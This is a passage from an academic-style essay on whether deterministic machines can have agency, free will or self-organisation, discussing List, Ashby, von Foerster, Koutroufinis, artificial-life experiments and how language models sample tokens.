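A more serious problem is that the line between Class II and Class III depends on what counts as the rule. The update rule G does not change. If the current T is treated as part of the system's state, a Class III system has a fixed next-state function like any other deterministic system, apart from the random error. Fixed equations govern both memristors in the simulations. Kagan and colleagues count the ordinary memristor's memory as part of its state but the adaptive one's sensitivity as part of its rule.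 That may be sensible, but Abel and colleagues say every judgement about adaptation requires a choice of this kind.

The proposal does not support the argument from determinism either. Without the error term, a Class III system is strictly determined, and adding the error does not move a system into a higher class.

### Description as evidence

A realist about agency can accept that the intentional stance predicts behaviour well and still deny that this is what makes something an agent. Tracks in the snow are good evidence that a fox has passed, but leaving tracks is not what makes an animal a fox. Successful prediction may likewise be evidence of agency without constituting it. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, makes a related distinction between two ways of studying agents. One, like field biology, is to decide when people can ascribe agency to a system by examining whether its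 behaviour makes sense only if it is acting. The other, like physiology, is to examine what internal organisation gives a system the capacity to act. Wong thinks an account of artificial agency has to balance the two.

Two chess programs could always make the same moves even if one works out the consequences of each move and the other looks its moves up in an enormous table. The intentional stance works equally well for predicting both. A realist can say that only the first program has reasons for its moves, and that the table just records the results of someone else's reasoning. Dennett could point out that no computer could store a table for every chess position, so in practice a program that plays well in positions nobody has prepared it for must be doing something like reasoning. But this reply uses good play as evidence of what happens inside the program, which is what the realist says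 matters.

Realists still have to say what more agency requires. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) offers one way to make Dennett's view more realist, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can interpret it that way. A short program might well be able to find the alternative moves and their scores in the memory of the chess program that calculates, but it could not find them in the table, which contains only the chosen moves. That would be a real difference between the two programs, even though each has only one possible next state.

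## The case that deterministic machines can choose at a higher level

List argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which one describes it. He therefore rejects the inference, used to argue against machine agency, that a machine with only one possible next state has only one possible action.

List calls this position "compatibilist libertarianism" in *Free will, determinism, and chance*. It is libertarian, in the philosophical sense, because it requires the agent's future to be open, and compatibilist because that future can be open even if physics is deterministic. List points out in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that Steward also thinks agency requires some form of indeterminism. But Steward means that nothing in the past, however detailed the description, settles what an agent will do. List requires only that more than one action be open given a description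 of the agent and its surroundings in the terms that psychologists and economists use.

### Three conditions

List's three conditions for free will are intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. An intentional agent acts on beliefs and desires, which he defines broadly enough that a machine could have both. Beliefs are representations of how things are, and desires are representations of a target or rankings of possible outcomes. List cites an argument by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a language model trained only to predict text may still develop internal states that work like beliefs, because an accurate map of the world helps with many predictions.

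List holds that intentional agents have alternative possibilities, because explaining an action by beliefs and desires presupposes that the agent had options. For example, when investigators ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, they want to know why it drove on rather than stopping.

Many compatibilists accept a weaker condition than List's second. They say that someone could have done otherwise if she would have succeeded had she tried. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, objects that this would count a woman as able to do otherwise even if a deep obsession meant she could never try anything else. He requires the other action to be unconditionally possible, so he needs a sense of "possible" that is compatible with determinism.

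### One macro-state, two actions

Imagine a delivery robot at a fork in the road. Its complete state is either a or b, which differ only in a few bits of memory. State a always leads to c, in which the robot turns left, and state b always leads to d, in which it turns right. The robot is strictly determined, since f(a) = c and f(b) = d.

An engineer might describe the same robot more loosely. It is at the fork, it wants to reach the depot, and it has calculated that both roads are equally short. This description, M, fits a and b equally well, so it is a macro-state that two micro-states can realise. Given a, the robot can only turn left. Given M, it can turn either way:

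Micro-level: a → c, b → d

Macro-level: M → left, M → right

List defines determinism in terms of histories, which are sequences of states over time. A set of possible histories is deterministic if, for any two histories h and h′ and any time t:

if h_t = h′_t, then h = h′

Here h_t is the part of h up to time t. Histories that agree up to some moment must therefore agree at every later moment. The robot's micro-histories (a, c) and (b, d) meet this condition because they differ from the start, but its macro-histories (M, left) and (M, right) violate it because they start the same and then diverge. List calls an action "agentially possible" if it occurs in at least one possible history that matches the actual history so far, when both are described at the level of the agent. Turning left and turning right are both agentially possible for the robot, though its micro-state allows only one of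 them.

### When coarse-graining opens the future

Butterfield (2011), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, gives the general condition for whether a deterministic system is also deterministic at the macro-level. Suppose we divide the system's micro-states into groups, each of which is a macro-state. If the members of each group always move on to the same next group, the macro-level is deterministic, and Butterfield says the two levels "mesh". If two members of one group, a and b, move on to different groups, the macro-level is indeterministic.

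Coarse-graining does not always create openness. *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) describes a few drops of blue dye in still water. Collisions with molecules send each particle of dye along a tangled path, yet the density of the dye across the tank follows a simple deterministic equation. Butterfield also discusses the case in which the micro-level is indeterministic but the macro-level is deterministic. True chance in a machine's circuits therefore does not guarantee openness in its program. Random variations in voltage make no difference if the hardware still reads the same 1s and 0s.

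List and Pivato (2015) state in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics and the philosophy of science* that coarse-graining need not preserve either determinism or indeterminism. List credits the general point to his own earlier work, to Butterfield and to a 2012 article by Jeff Yoshimi. This result refutes the claim that determinism in the parts implies determinism in every description of the whole. But it shows only what is possible, and does not establish that any particular brain or program is open at the level of its beliefs and goals.

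In the robot's case, one could also restore determinism by splitting M into a and b. For some chaotic systems this remedy fails. List and Pivato consider a number s between 0 and 1 that changes at each step by a fixed rule:

f(s) = 2s if s ≤ ½, and f(s) = 2 − 2s if s > ½

Suppose an observer records only whether the number is in the lower half (A) or the upper half (B). From 1/7 the number goes to 2/7, 4/7 and 6/7, and the record is A, A, B, B. From 1/9 it goes to 2/9, 4/9 and 8/9, and the record is A, A, A, B. The two records match for the first two letters and differ at the third. However long the record is, either letter can come next, as with tosses of a fair coin. The record would still be indeterministic if the observer divided the line into eight intervals, or any other finite number.

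### Openness without choice

A real coin toss is open in the same way. "The coin is spinning upwards" fits many micro-states, some of which lead to heads and others to tails, but nobody thinks the coin chooses. List can agree, because a coin has no beliefs or desires and so fails the first and third conditions.

It is harder to explain why an agent's openness is not just randomness within the agent. If the agent's state leaves two actions open, whichever one happens looks like a fluke, as Jane's choice of Hawaii did. List replies that an action can be possible for an agent without being rational for it. When Martin Luther refused to withdraw his criticism of the Catholic Church, he supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other." List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his convictions. Standing firm was the one option he could fully endorse, so it was not a fluke.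 This reply works for Luther but not for Jane, who had good reasons for both holidays, or for the robot, which had no reason to prefer either road.

The reply also creates a problem for the claim that machines can choose. By List's formal definition, Luther could have recanted only if there is a possible history in which he has the same convictions and the same past, as far as a psychologist could describe them, and recants. That is plausible for people, who sometimes act against their better judgement, as List points out theories of decision-making allow, but not for a chess program that always plays the move with the highest score. If a description of the program's beliefs and goals includes the scores, every micro-state that fits the description leads to the same move, so only one of the thirty legal moves the program compares is agentially possible.

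List's argument about AI has a gap. He accepts that determinism at the psychological level would undermine free will, but he infers that a machine has alternative possibilities if the best explanation of its behaviour mentions options. A machine can compare options and still be deterministic at the level of its beliefs and goals, in which case it lacks the openness that his formal argument describes.

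### Whether the openness is only ignorance

A critic may say that M leaves two actions open only because it omits the information that decides between them. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, turns this objection into a model. The physical state in his example has the value 0, 1 or 2 and keeps it throughout. Values 1 and 2 correspond to the same state of the agent at first but later lead to different actions. If the three values have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, an agent whose value is 1 or 2 takes the first action with this probability:

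0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375

In the model, the agent takes the second action with probability 0.625, so both actions seem possible. But Gebharter argues that in a deterministic world the physical state has one actual value, which should have probability 1 while the others have probability 0, so only one action is possible. He concludes that the model might explain why agents feel free, since they do not know their own micro-states, but does not show that they are free.

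List and Pivato had already answered a similar objection about chance. They propose that a probability reflects only ignorance if it becomes 0 or 1 once someone knows the complete history at the relevant level. Suppose a gambler is about to throw two dice. At the level of dice and tables, even the complete history leaves a 1/36 chance that both will show a one. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, an onlooker may still give the double one a probability of 1/36, but this reflects only ignorance, because the result is already a fact at that level. List and Pivato also call it a "category mistake" to bring a micro-state into a question about macro-level chances.

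Their distinction between the two cases is sound, but the charge of a category mistake fails because every micro-history determines a macro-history, so the question of which way the robot will turn, given a, has a clear answer. List and Pivato also concede that their test would work even if people used macro-level descriptions only because of their own limitations. The test therefore shows that the future is open relative to a description, which Gebharter need not deny. List still needs a reason to think that this description is the one that matters for agency.

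List bases his argument on what we need to explain behaviour. Economists need unemployment to explain what happens in an economy, so it would be absurd to deny that it exists because quantum mechanics does not mention it. List thinks beliefs and intentions are just as necessary for explaining behaviour. Suppose a passenger asks one taxi driver for Victoria Station and another for King's Cross, and reaches both. Both drivers understood the request and had a reason to comply, but it would be extremely hard to describe what the two journeys have in common in terms of neurons and engine parts. Theories that explain behaviour through beliefs and intentions also represent people as choosing between options, so List concludes that the options are real too.

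The comparison with unemployment is imperfect because physics leaves unemployment out without implying that there is none, whereas the robot's micro-state does imply that it will turn left. List could answer that this settles what the robot will do, not what it can do. But explanations of choice may need less than he thinks. To explain why a chess program took a queen rather than a pawn, one has to mention that it compared the two captures and scored taking the queen higher, but one does not have to assume that it could have taken the pawn in the same macro-state. The need for such explanations is therefore better evidence that agents consider several options than that several are open to them.

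### "Could have done otherwise"

List also appeals to how people use the word "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued in 1977 that it always carries an implicit "in view of" qualification. A traveller in London may say that she can fly to Paris, in view of the available transport, and then that she cannot, in view of the price. List thinks that a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise means in view of the murderer's capacities as an agent, not in view of every physical detail leading up to the crime. The same reading fits the diner who could have ordered the fish.

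Dennett and Christopher Taylor defended a related view in 2002. To decide whether someone could have done otherwise, they consider situations slightly different from the actual one, instead of only identical ones. On this view, the robot could have turned right because it does so in a very similar situation. List finds this method somewhat ad hoc, and his own account allows only differences that leave the agent's psychological state unchanged. The two methods can give different results. If a tiny physical change made the robot want to go somewhere else, a test that allowed all small physical changes would count the resulting turn as something the robot could have done, while List's would not. However, List's method is only as precise as the theory used to decide which differences are psychological.

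Surveys give each side some support. List cites the compatibilist majority in David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers. But some compatibilists think free will does not require alternative possibilities at all, as Dennett argued in 1984. So although most respondents do not regard determinism as a threat to free will, they may not share List's reason.

Ordinary people may think that determinism rules out free will, as the title of a 2025 study by Carstensen and colleagues suggests, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*. (Dualists think the mind is not physical.) List cites the study as evidence that, in common sense, a free choice requires more than one possible course of action. This supports his decision to keep alternative possibilities as a condition of free will, but makes it harder for him to claim that common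 sense is on his side. In 2012 he imagined physicists announcing that the universe is deterministic, and predicted that people would carry on deliberating and holding each other responsible. They might well do so, but if they think determinism rules out free will, they would not be relying on List's distinction between levels.

### Chess computers and language-model agents

List does not attribute free will to the thermostat or the chess computer, even though people can describe them as choosing, because explanations that do not mention choice work equally well for them and are, by some standards, simpler. With people, explanations in terms of choice are often indispensable. He adds that the same could be true of an AI system so complex that no other kind of explanation is feasible in practice.

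This is convincing for the thermostat, whose whole rule fits in a sentence. It is less so for the chess computer, because the short way to state its function from each position to the next is to say that the program scores the legal moves and plays the best one. List concedes in a footnote that a rule which refers to the program's objective may not eliminate choice from the explanation. Which explanations are feasible in practice also depends on who is explaining. List can accept this, because he treats a good explanation only as evidence of agency. But then the success of a simpler explanation removes the need to attribute free will to the chess computer without showing that it has none.

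Many AI systems act only when someone prompts them, which Barandiaran and Almendros count against language models. List replies that such a system could have free will while it is working on a task and lose it temporarily afterwards, like an animal in hibernation. He also attributes free will to the whole AI system rather than the computer that runs it, just as people attribute it to a person rather than a brain.

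In a 2025 article that draws on List's three conditions, Frank Martela argued that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". List considers this broadly consistent with his own approach, though he aims to provide a framework, not to show that current systems have free will. He rejects Martela's distinction between "functional" and "physical" free will because it may suggest that the functional kind is inferior. List holds that there is only one kind of free will, and that it exists at the level of agents.

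The second condition may add little, as an AI agent that fixes software bugs illustrates. Suppose a developer runs the agent twice on the same bug, with the same instructions but a different seed for the pseudorandom numbers. The agent may start by opening one file in the first run and a different file in the second. If the macro-state includes the task and the text so far but not the seed, both actions are agentially possible, as both turns were for the robot. If the developer instead sets the software to pick the most probable token every time, the same text always leads to the same action, so only that action is agentially possible.

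It would be strange if the developer could give the agent free will, or take it away, by changing this setting. The seed has nothing to do with the agent's goals, so the variation it causes is no more a choice than the result of a coin toss. List could reply that the macro-state should leave out the text's exact wording too, so some openness would remain under either setting. But that openness would also come from details unrelated to the agent's goals. Any case that the agent chooses which file to open has to rest on List's other two conditions, that it has beliefs and goals and that these make the difference to what it does.

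## Whether deterministic systems can organise themselves

Hofkirchner divides systems into machines, which are strictly determined, and self-organising systems, which are not. This division fails if a strictly determined system can organise itself. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, coined the term "self-organizing system" in 1947 for such a case. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*, he wanted to show that a strictly deterministic machine could change its own organisation. But in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) argued that neither a machine nor an organism can really change its own organisation.

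### Ashby's fixed rule

By the "organisation" of a system, Ashby meant the rule that takes each state to the next, the function f in s(t+1) = f(s(t)). A system that organised itself would therefore have to change f. Cosma Shalizi's *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a page of notes on Ashby's work, summarises why he thought this impossible. Suppose that the system follows one rule in some states and a second rule in the others:

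s(t+1) = f₁(s(t)) if s(t) is in group A

s(t+1) = f₂(s(t)) if s(t) is in group B

Together, these two lines form a single rule that never changes. If an outside input switches the system from f₁ to f₂, the system's rule changes, but the system has not changed it by itself. Counting the source of the input as part of the system gives a larger system, which again has a fixed rule.

Ashby concluded that a machine S can only appear to organise itself, and only while it interacts with another machine x. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes him as saying that S can then be self-organising within the whole, S + x. The physicist Heinz von Foerster had reached a similar view by 1960. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, he argued that organisms organise themselves only together with their environments.

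The 1947 paper used the same definition and explained why a machine can appear to change. Some variables in a machine stay constant for a long time and then jump to a new value. An observer who leaves them out of the description sees the other variables follow one rule and then suddenly follow another.

Ashby built a machine of this kind, the homeostat, in 1948 to keep a few essential variables within safe limits. When a disturbance pushed them outside those limits, a second level of the machine reset the connections between its parts at random until it found a setting that worked. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Ashby's 1962 paper, stresses that everything new in the homeostat's behaviour came from this random resetting. But Ashby had taken the random values from a printed table and wired them into four switches with 25 positions each, so the finished machine could only step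 through combinations he had fixed beforehand.

Ashby's argument that machines do not reorganise themselves applies to organisms too, and it does not depend on determinism. If a system's state fixes only the probabilities of what comes next, the rule that gives those probabilities is as constant as f. Hofkirchner might welcome the conclusion about machines, but by the same argument an organism with several possible next states would be no better able to change its own rule than a clock.

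Shalizi doubts that most people mean this by self-organisation, and he is surely right. When convection cells form in a pan of oil, the pattern of flow changes but the laws of fluid motion stay the same. A system can therefore follow a fixed rule and still organise itself in the usual sense.

Ashby thought that deterministic systems routinely produce order. Most of a system's states are not equilibria, so as it moves towards equilibrium it goes from many possible states to few. It "rejects" the states it leaves and "retains" the one it stays in. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes his conclusion that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection".

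"Every machine" is too strong. Shalizi notes that some chaotic systems wander over almost all of their possible states and never settle. A machine with only four states may not settle either. If its rule takes 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1, it keeps cycling through all four states and eliminates none. If the rule instead takes every state to 3, the machine ends in 3 wherever it started. Both machines are strictly determined, but only the second selects in Ashby's sense.

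This is also a much weaker sense of "select" than Hofkirchner's, which requires that several responses be open to the system. Ashby's machine has only one path from each state, and paths from different states merge. A marble "selects" the bottom of a bowl in this sense, because it ends up there wherever in the bowl it is released. Ashby's argument shows that strictly determined systems can produce order, but not that they choose anything.

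### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster divided machines into two kinds. In a trivial machine, the output depends only on the present input. A non-trivial machine also has an internal state, which changes as it runs:

o(t) = F(i(t), s(t))

s(t+1) = Z(i(t), s(t))

The first line describes the thermostat with a memory, and the second describes how the memory changes. F and Z are fixed, so the machine is strictly determined.

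Even a small machine of this kind can be hard to understand from outside. With four possible inputs and four possible outputs, there are only 4⁴ = 256 trivial machines, and four trials are enough to identify one. If the machine also has four internal states, there are 16 combinations of input and state, and each can lead to any of 16 combinations of output and next state, which gives 16¹⁶ machines, or about 18 billion billion. Many of them behave alike, but there are still too many different ones to test one by one. Von Foerster concluded that observers who see only the inputs and outputs cannot in practice predict a non-trivial machine, even though its makers know exactly how it works.

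Koutroufinis (2017), in *Organism, Machine, Process*, uses this idea to distinguish organisms from everything else. In an engine, the cylinder constrains the piston's movement, but the piston does not reshape the cylinder except by wearing it out. Likewise, running a non-trivial machine never alters F or Z. Koutroufinis argues that organisms do alter their own structure. An embryo makes new kinds of protein, so equations describing it would have to change in number and form as it grew. He concludes that no computer could calculate the development of a real organism.

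Koutroufinis groups ordinary self-organising systems, such as convection cells, flames and whirlpools, with machines. He says their models have the logic of a machine because fixed equations and outside conditions govern them. Hofkirchner, by contrast, considers convection cells self-organising and therefore not strictly determined. If Koutroufinis is right, self-organisation does not explain what machines lack.

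The line Koutroufinis draws between organisms and machines is also doubtful. He points out that models of cells need far more fixed numbers, or parameters, than variables. One model of yeast has 36 variables and 143 parameters, and one of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* has 16 variables and more than 1,900 parameters. But these figures reflect only how much the modellers had to supply. A program can create new variables and rewrite parts of itself while it runs, although by Ashby's argument a fixed rule still determines how it does so. Koutroufinis answers that such a machine must have a highest level of rules that it cannot change. Yet he also lists the laws of nature among the things an organism cannot change, so the organism may have a highest level as well.

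### One equation with two outcomes

The simplest model of a system that "chooses" between two forms of order is a single equation:

dx/dt = rx − x³

The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes. In the pan of oil, x could be the speed at which the liquid circulates at some spot, positive for clockwise motion and negative for anticlockwise. The number r would measure how far the heating is above the threshold for convection. The equation greatly simplifies the behaviour of real oil, but the mathematics is exact.

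If r is negative, x returns to 0 after any disturbance, so the oil stays still. If r is positive, 0 remains a resting state, but an unstable one, like a pencil balanced on its tip. Two new, stable resting states appear at √r and −√r. This change in the number and stability of a system's resting states is called a bifurcation.

At r = 1 the stable states are +1 and −1. If x starts at 0.001, the term x³ is negligible at first, so x grows exponentially. It passes 0.5 after about 6.4 units of time and 0.9 after about 7.6, then levels off towards +1. A start at −0.001 follows the mirror image of this path to −1. If x starts a thousand times closer to zero, at 0.000001, it takes about 14.5 units to pass 0.9 but still approaches +1. It stays at 0 only if it starts at exactly 0.

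So two outcomes are possible given r, but only one if the exact value of x is also given. Fleissner and Hofkirchner's claim that one cause can have several effects is true of this system if "cause" means the heating, but false if it means the complete state.

Living cells can contain similar switches. Koutroufinis discusses a model from 2000 of two genes, each of which makes a protein that blocks the other. If U and V are the scaled amounts of the two proteins, a symmetrical version of the model is:

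dU/dt = 10/(1 + V²) − U

dV/dt = 10/(1 + U²) − V

This circuit has two stable states. In one, U is about 9.9 and V about 0.1, and in the other the values are reversed. Whichever protein starts at the higher level stays higher. Two bacteria with the same genes, in the same surroundings, could therefore respond differently to the same signal even though each was strictly determined.

### Fluctuations at the critical point

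Ilya Prigogine, a chemist who won the Nobel Prize for work on systems far from equilibrium, emphasised what the equation leaves out. Molecules in a liquid are always moving, so x is never exactly 0. Above the threshold, one of these small movements grows until it fills the pan. The usual way to model this is to add a random term:

dx/dt = rx − x³ + noise

Those who follow Prigogine take this as evidence that chance plays a real role in forming order. The preface by Arshinov and Fuchs summarises two versions of this view. Dobronravova holds that a fluctuation causes the new order by selecting the outcome at a bifurcation, though only from outcomes that the system's own dynamics have defined. Annette Schlemm, another contributor to their collection, thinks that a law of nature fixes a range of possibilities for the parts of a system, that chance determines which of them becomes real, and that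 a new range appears at a bifurcation.

Both are good descriptions of the model, but the model does not show that the future is open. The noise represents molecular motion that x leaves out, and in classical physics that motion is strictly determined. Prigogine later proposed that the basic laws for unstable systems should describe probabilities instead of single paths, which would make the future open. This is a proposal about physics, and the mathematics of bifurcations does not depend on it.

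If a programmer simulates the system using pseudorandom numbers for the noise and starts x at 0, about half the runs will end near +1 and half near −1, and the seed determines where each run ends. Order forms just as it does with truly random noise. Self-organisation of this kind needs small differences to amplify, but those differences can come from a deterministic process.

### Experiments in artificial worlds

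Researchers in artificial life build systems with lifelike behaviour, usually in computer simulations. Many of these systems are strictly deterministic. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* treats cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a local rule, as examples of self-organisation because no central controller arranges their patterns.

Conway's Game of Life is the best-known case of a deterministic system organising itself. A glider has five live cells, and after four steps it has the same shape again, one cell further along a diagonal. The rule uses no random numbers, so the only input is the starting grid.

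Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, use this world to ask how far a system determines its own next state and how far its surroundings do. They begin with a single cell, whose eight neighbours can be live or dead in 2⁸ = 256 arrangements. A live cell stays live in 84 of these, and a dead cell comes to life in 56. If all arrangements are equally likely, the cell's chance of being live at the next step is 0.33 if it is live now and 0.22 if it is dead. The average is 0.27, so knowing the cell's own state shifts the chance by only about 0.05, much less than knowing its neighbours' states does.

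The complete grid allows only one next state, so these probabilities come entirely from ignoring how the neighbours are arranged. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands can therefore measure a kind of self-determination in a strictly determined world. They regard it as necessary but not sufficient for agency, and they say it involves no mind.

In the Game of Life, people usually choose the interesting patterns. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google tested whether self-copying programs could arise without anyone designing or rewarding them. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and the rest did nothing. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps, and separated them again. Since the instructions could copy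 and overwrite bytes, the programs could alter each other and themselves.

For a long time little seemed to happen. Then, in about 40 per cent of runs, a program that copied itself appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over much of the soup. This could happen even with random mutations switched off. In another, very simple programming language, no self-copying programs arose, although the researchers could write one by hand. The sources of chance were the initial bytes, the pairings and the mutations. A pseudorandom generator can supply all three, in which case its seed determines whether and when a self-copying program appears.

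Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin studied self-organisation in familiar sorting algorithms in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024). Normally one program sorts a whole list of numbers, but in their version each number ran the sorting rule for itself. In bubble sort, for example, a number compared itself with its neighbours and swapped places if they were in the wrong order. The lists still became sorted. When the researchers froze some numbers so that they could not move on their own, the others often worked around them. The list sometimes became less sorted before it improved, which Zhang and colleagues compared with delayed gratification.

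They also mixed numbers that followed different sorting rules. At the start, about half of each number's neighbours followed the same rule as it did, as expected by chance. Partway through sorting, this share rose to between about 60 and 70 per cent, although none of the rules grouped numbers by the rule they followed. It then fell back to half, because a number's final place depended only on its value.

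Here the random seed may not determine the whole run, because each number had its own thread, a stream of instructions that the computer runs alongside others. The operating system sets which thread runs next, so the same shuffled list can go through different swaps in different runs. This variation does not make the process undetermined, because the timing of the threads is part of the computer's complete state and inputs. If a programmer fixed the order in which the threads took turns, the same list would go through the same swaps every time.

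Gautier Hamon and colleagues searched for something closer to behaviour in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata Using Diversity Search*, released in 2024 and published in *Science Advances* in 2025. They used Lenia, a version of the Game of Life in which cells take a continuous range of values instead of two. Their search program selected a target, such as a place that a pattern should reach, and adjusted the rule and the starting pattern until the pattern came closer. It then added obstacles and selected harder targets. The search found patterns that travelled, kept their shape after collisions and changed direction around obstacles, including obstacles in arrangements that had not occurred during the search.

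These patterns have no controller, since every cell follows the same local rule. Once the experimenters have set the rule, the starting pattern and the obstacles, the run is strictly determined. The patterns organise themselves as they move, but finding them took an outside search with a target. That search used random choices, though a seed can fix those too.

*Self-Organization and Artificial Life* reports experiments with more than a thousand physical robots at once, in which groups can form shapes or make decisions through local interactions. A seed may fix the random numbers in the robots' programs, but not the noise in their motors and sensors. Groups of robots can thus organise themselves whether or not anyone can repeat a run exactly.

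The more recent *Dalek* (2026) combines several of these abilities in agent machines that repair and reproduce themselves from a stored description. In one experiment, a machine rewrote one of its components from its specification, and the machine's offspring inherited the new version. In another, several machines built and maintained a network, and when one went down, a neighbour restarted it from its own records. According to the paper, however, the choice of what to change comes from outside. The repairs are also a weaker example of self-organisation than the network, because each machine follows a complete description of itself.

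### Goals in the eye of the observer

A critic can accept all these results and still deny that the systems have agency, for example by extending Brunner's point about the Game of Life and arguing that gliders, replicating programs and the rest are only weakly emergent. But self-organisation, as most scientists use the word, does not require strong emergence, and nobody has shown that a bacterium is more than weakly emergent either.

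The critic can also reply that observers read the order, and especially the goals, into the system. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, argue that the same system can appear to organise or disorganise itself depending on how finely one describes it. This can happen with just four states. Suppose the system is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 3, and its rule keeps it in 1 but moves it from 3 to 2. After one step, it is equally likely to be in 1 or 2.

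| How the observer groups the states | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | Either group, with equal chances | Certainly the first group |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | Certainly the first group | Either group, with equal chances |

The first observer sees disorder turn into order and the second sees the reverse, and both are right about the same deterministic step. One common definition treats self-organisation as a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the state is, so whether a system counts as self-organising under that definition can depend on the grouping.

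Some descriptions of the experiments depend on the observer more than others do. If a string of bytes occurs once in the soup and later occurs thousands of times, it has spread, whatever anyone calls it. Describing the detours in the sorting experiment as "delayed gratification" depends more on the observer. The detours are real, but the patience is metaphorical, because each number compares itself with other numbers and has no representation of a sorted list, so it cannot accept a setback for the sake of one.

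The moving patterns in Lenia fall somewhere in between. They keep their shape and, unlike a marble, get past obstacles they have not met before. However, the targets belonged to the search program. Kenton and colleagues test for agency by asking whether a system would adapt if its actions had different consequences. Nothing in a pattern's fixed local rule suggests that it would learn to seek out obstacles if touching them began to help it survive. By this standard, the search is a better candidate for an agent than the patterns it found.

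### Striano's revised determinism

Some philosophers would rather revise the idea of determinism than give up the link between agency and openness. Striano does this in *Can Artificial Agents Act?* by returning to cybernetics. He distinguishes linear causation, in which one part acts on another, from the circular causation of feedback, in which the result of an action changes what the system does next. He argues that the effects of a simple interaction are predictable, while the outcomes of a whole system full of feedback are contingent and unpredictable, even though every effect still has a cause.

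Striano uses this to distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine carries out steps that others have set. An autonomous machine, which he prefers to call "reflexive", can adjust its behaviour in light of what it has or has not achieved. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. It has what he calls an inner purpose, which is to solve problems in a finite number of steps and revise its strategies according to the results. He concludes that such systems act, and that acting requires neither consciousness nor a will.

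The distinction between the two kinds of machine is useful, because a chess program that learns from its defeats differs from one that repeats them, and the difference does not depend on chance. But feedback does not require a new conception of determinism. Each result of the chaotic rule 4x(1 − x) becomes the next value of x, yet the sequence is strictly determined. A thermostat and a room also influence each other, yet for any given weather their joint state can have only one successor.

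Striano says that outcomes remain open because they depend on a system's inputs and on how it selects among them. Strict determinism allows for this dependence, since it requires only that the system's state and inputs together fix what happens next. Steward would therefore find nothing in Striano's proposal that lets an agent settle the future. Compatibilists could accept his account of reflexive machines without the claim that feedback leaves outcomes open.

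## How far computers and organisms are in fact determined

Whether determinism separates machines from organisms depends partly on how far each is in fact determined. Most software is strictly determined, although a machine does not have to be. It is not known whether organisms are strictly determined.

### How a language model picks a word

A language model's probabilities for the next token start out as scores. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate the conversion with a customer-service agent that has four possible next steps. If z_i is the score of step i, its probability is:

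p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is a setting called the temperature, and the sum runs over all four steps.

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

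A low temperature concentrates the probability on the step with the highest score, and a high temperature spreads it out. To pick a step, the software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a number in that range. At T = 1, looking up the order covers the line from 0 to 0.637, and escalating the case covers it from 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.7 makes the agent escalate the case. At T = 0.5, the same draw makes it look up the order, because that step now covers more of the line. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the step with the highest score without drawing a number.

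The draws normally come from a pseudorandom generator, whose internal state depends on the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output is a deterministic function of this state, the model, the text, the settings and the details of the arithmetic.

Computers can also get random bits from physical noise. Many processors contain a small circuit that balances between 0 and 1 until thermal noise, the random motion of electrons, tips it one way. The processor typically uses these bits to seed a pseudorandom generator, and reseeds it often. A quantum generator may instead send single photons at a half-silvered mirror and record a 0 or a 1 depending on whether each photon passes through or bounces off.

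Thermal noise may be strictly determined, like the motion of molecules in heated oil. Photons are a better candidate for true chance. If the standard account of quantum mechanics is right, an agent that takes its random draws from photons is not strictly determined. Machines are therefore often strictly determined, but they don't have to be.

### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so the same question should always get the same answer. In practice it often does not, because of rounding. Computers usually keep about sixteen significant digits of a number, and language models often store only two or three. Writing out 10^20 + 0.1 in full takes 22 digits, so a computer rounds it to 10^20. The order of operations then matters:

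(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

The same large matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on one graphics chip, gives exactly the same result every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, uses this test to show that a common explanation for nondeterminism in language models is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, outputs vary because the chip does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

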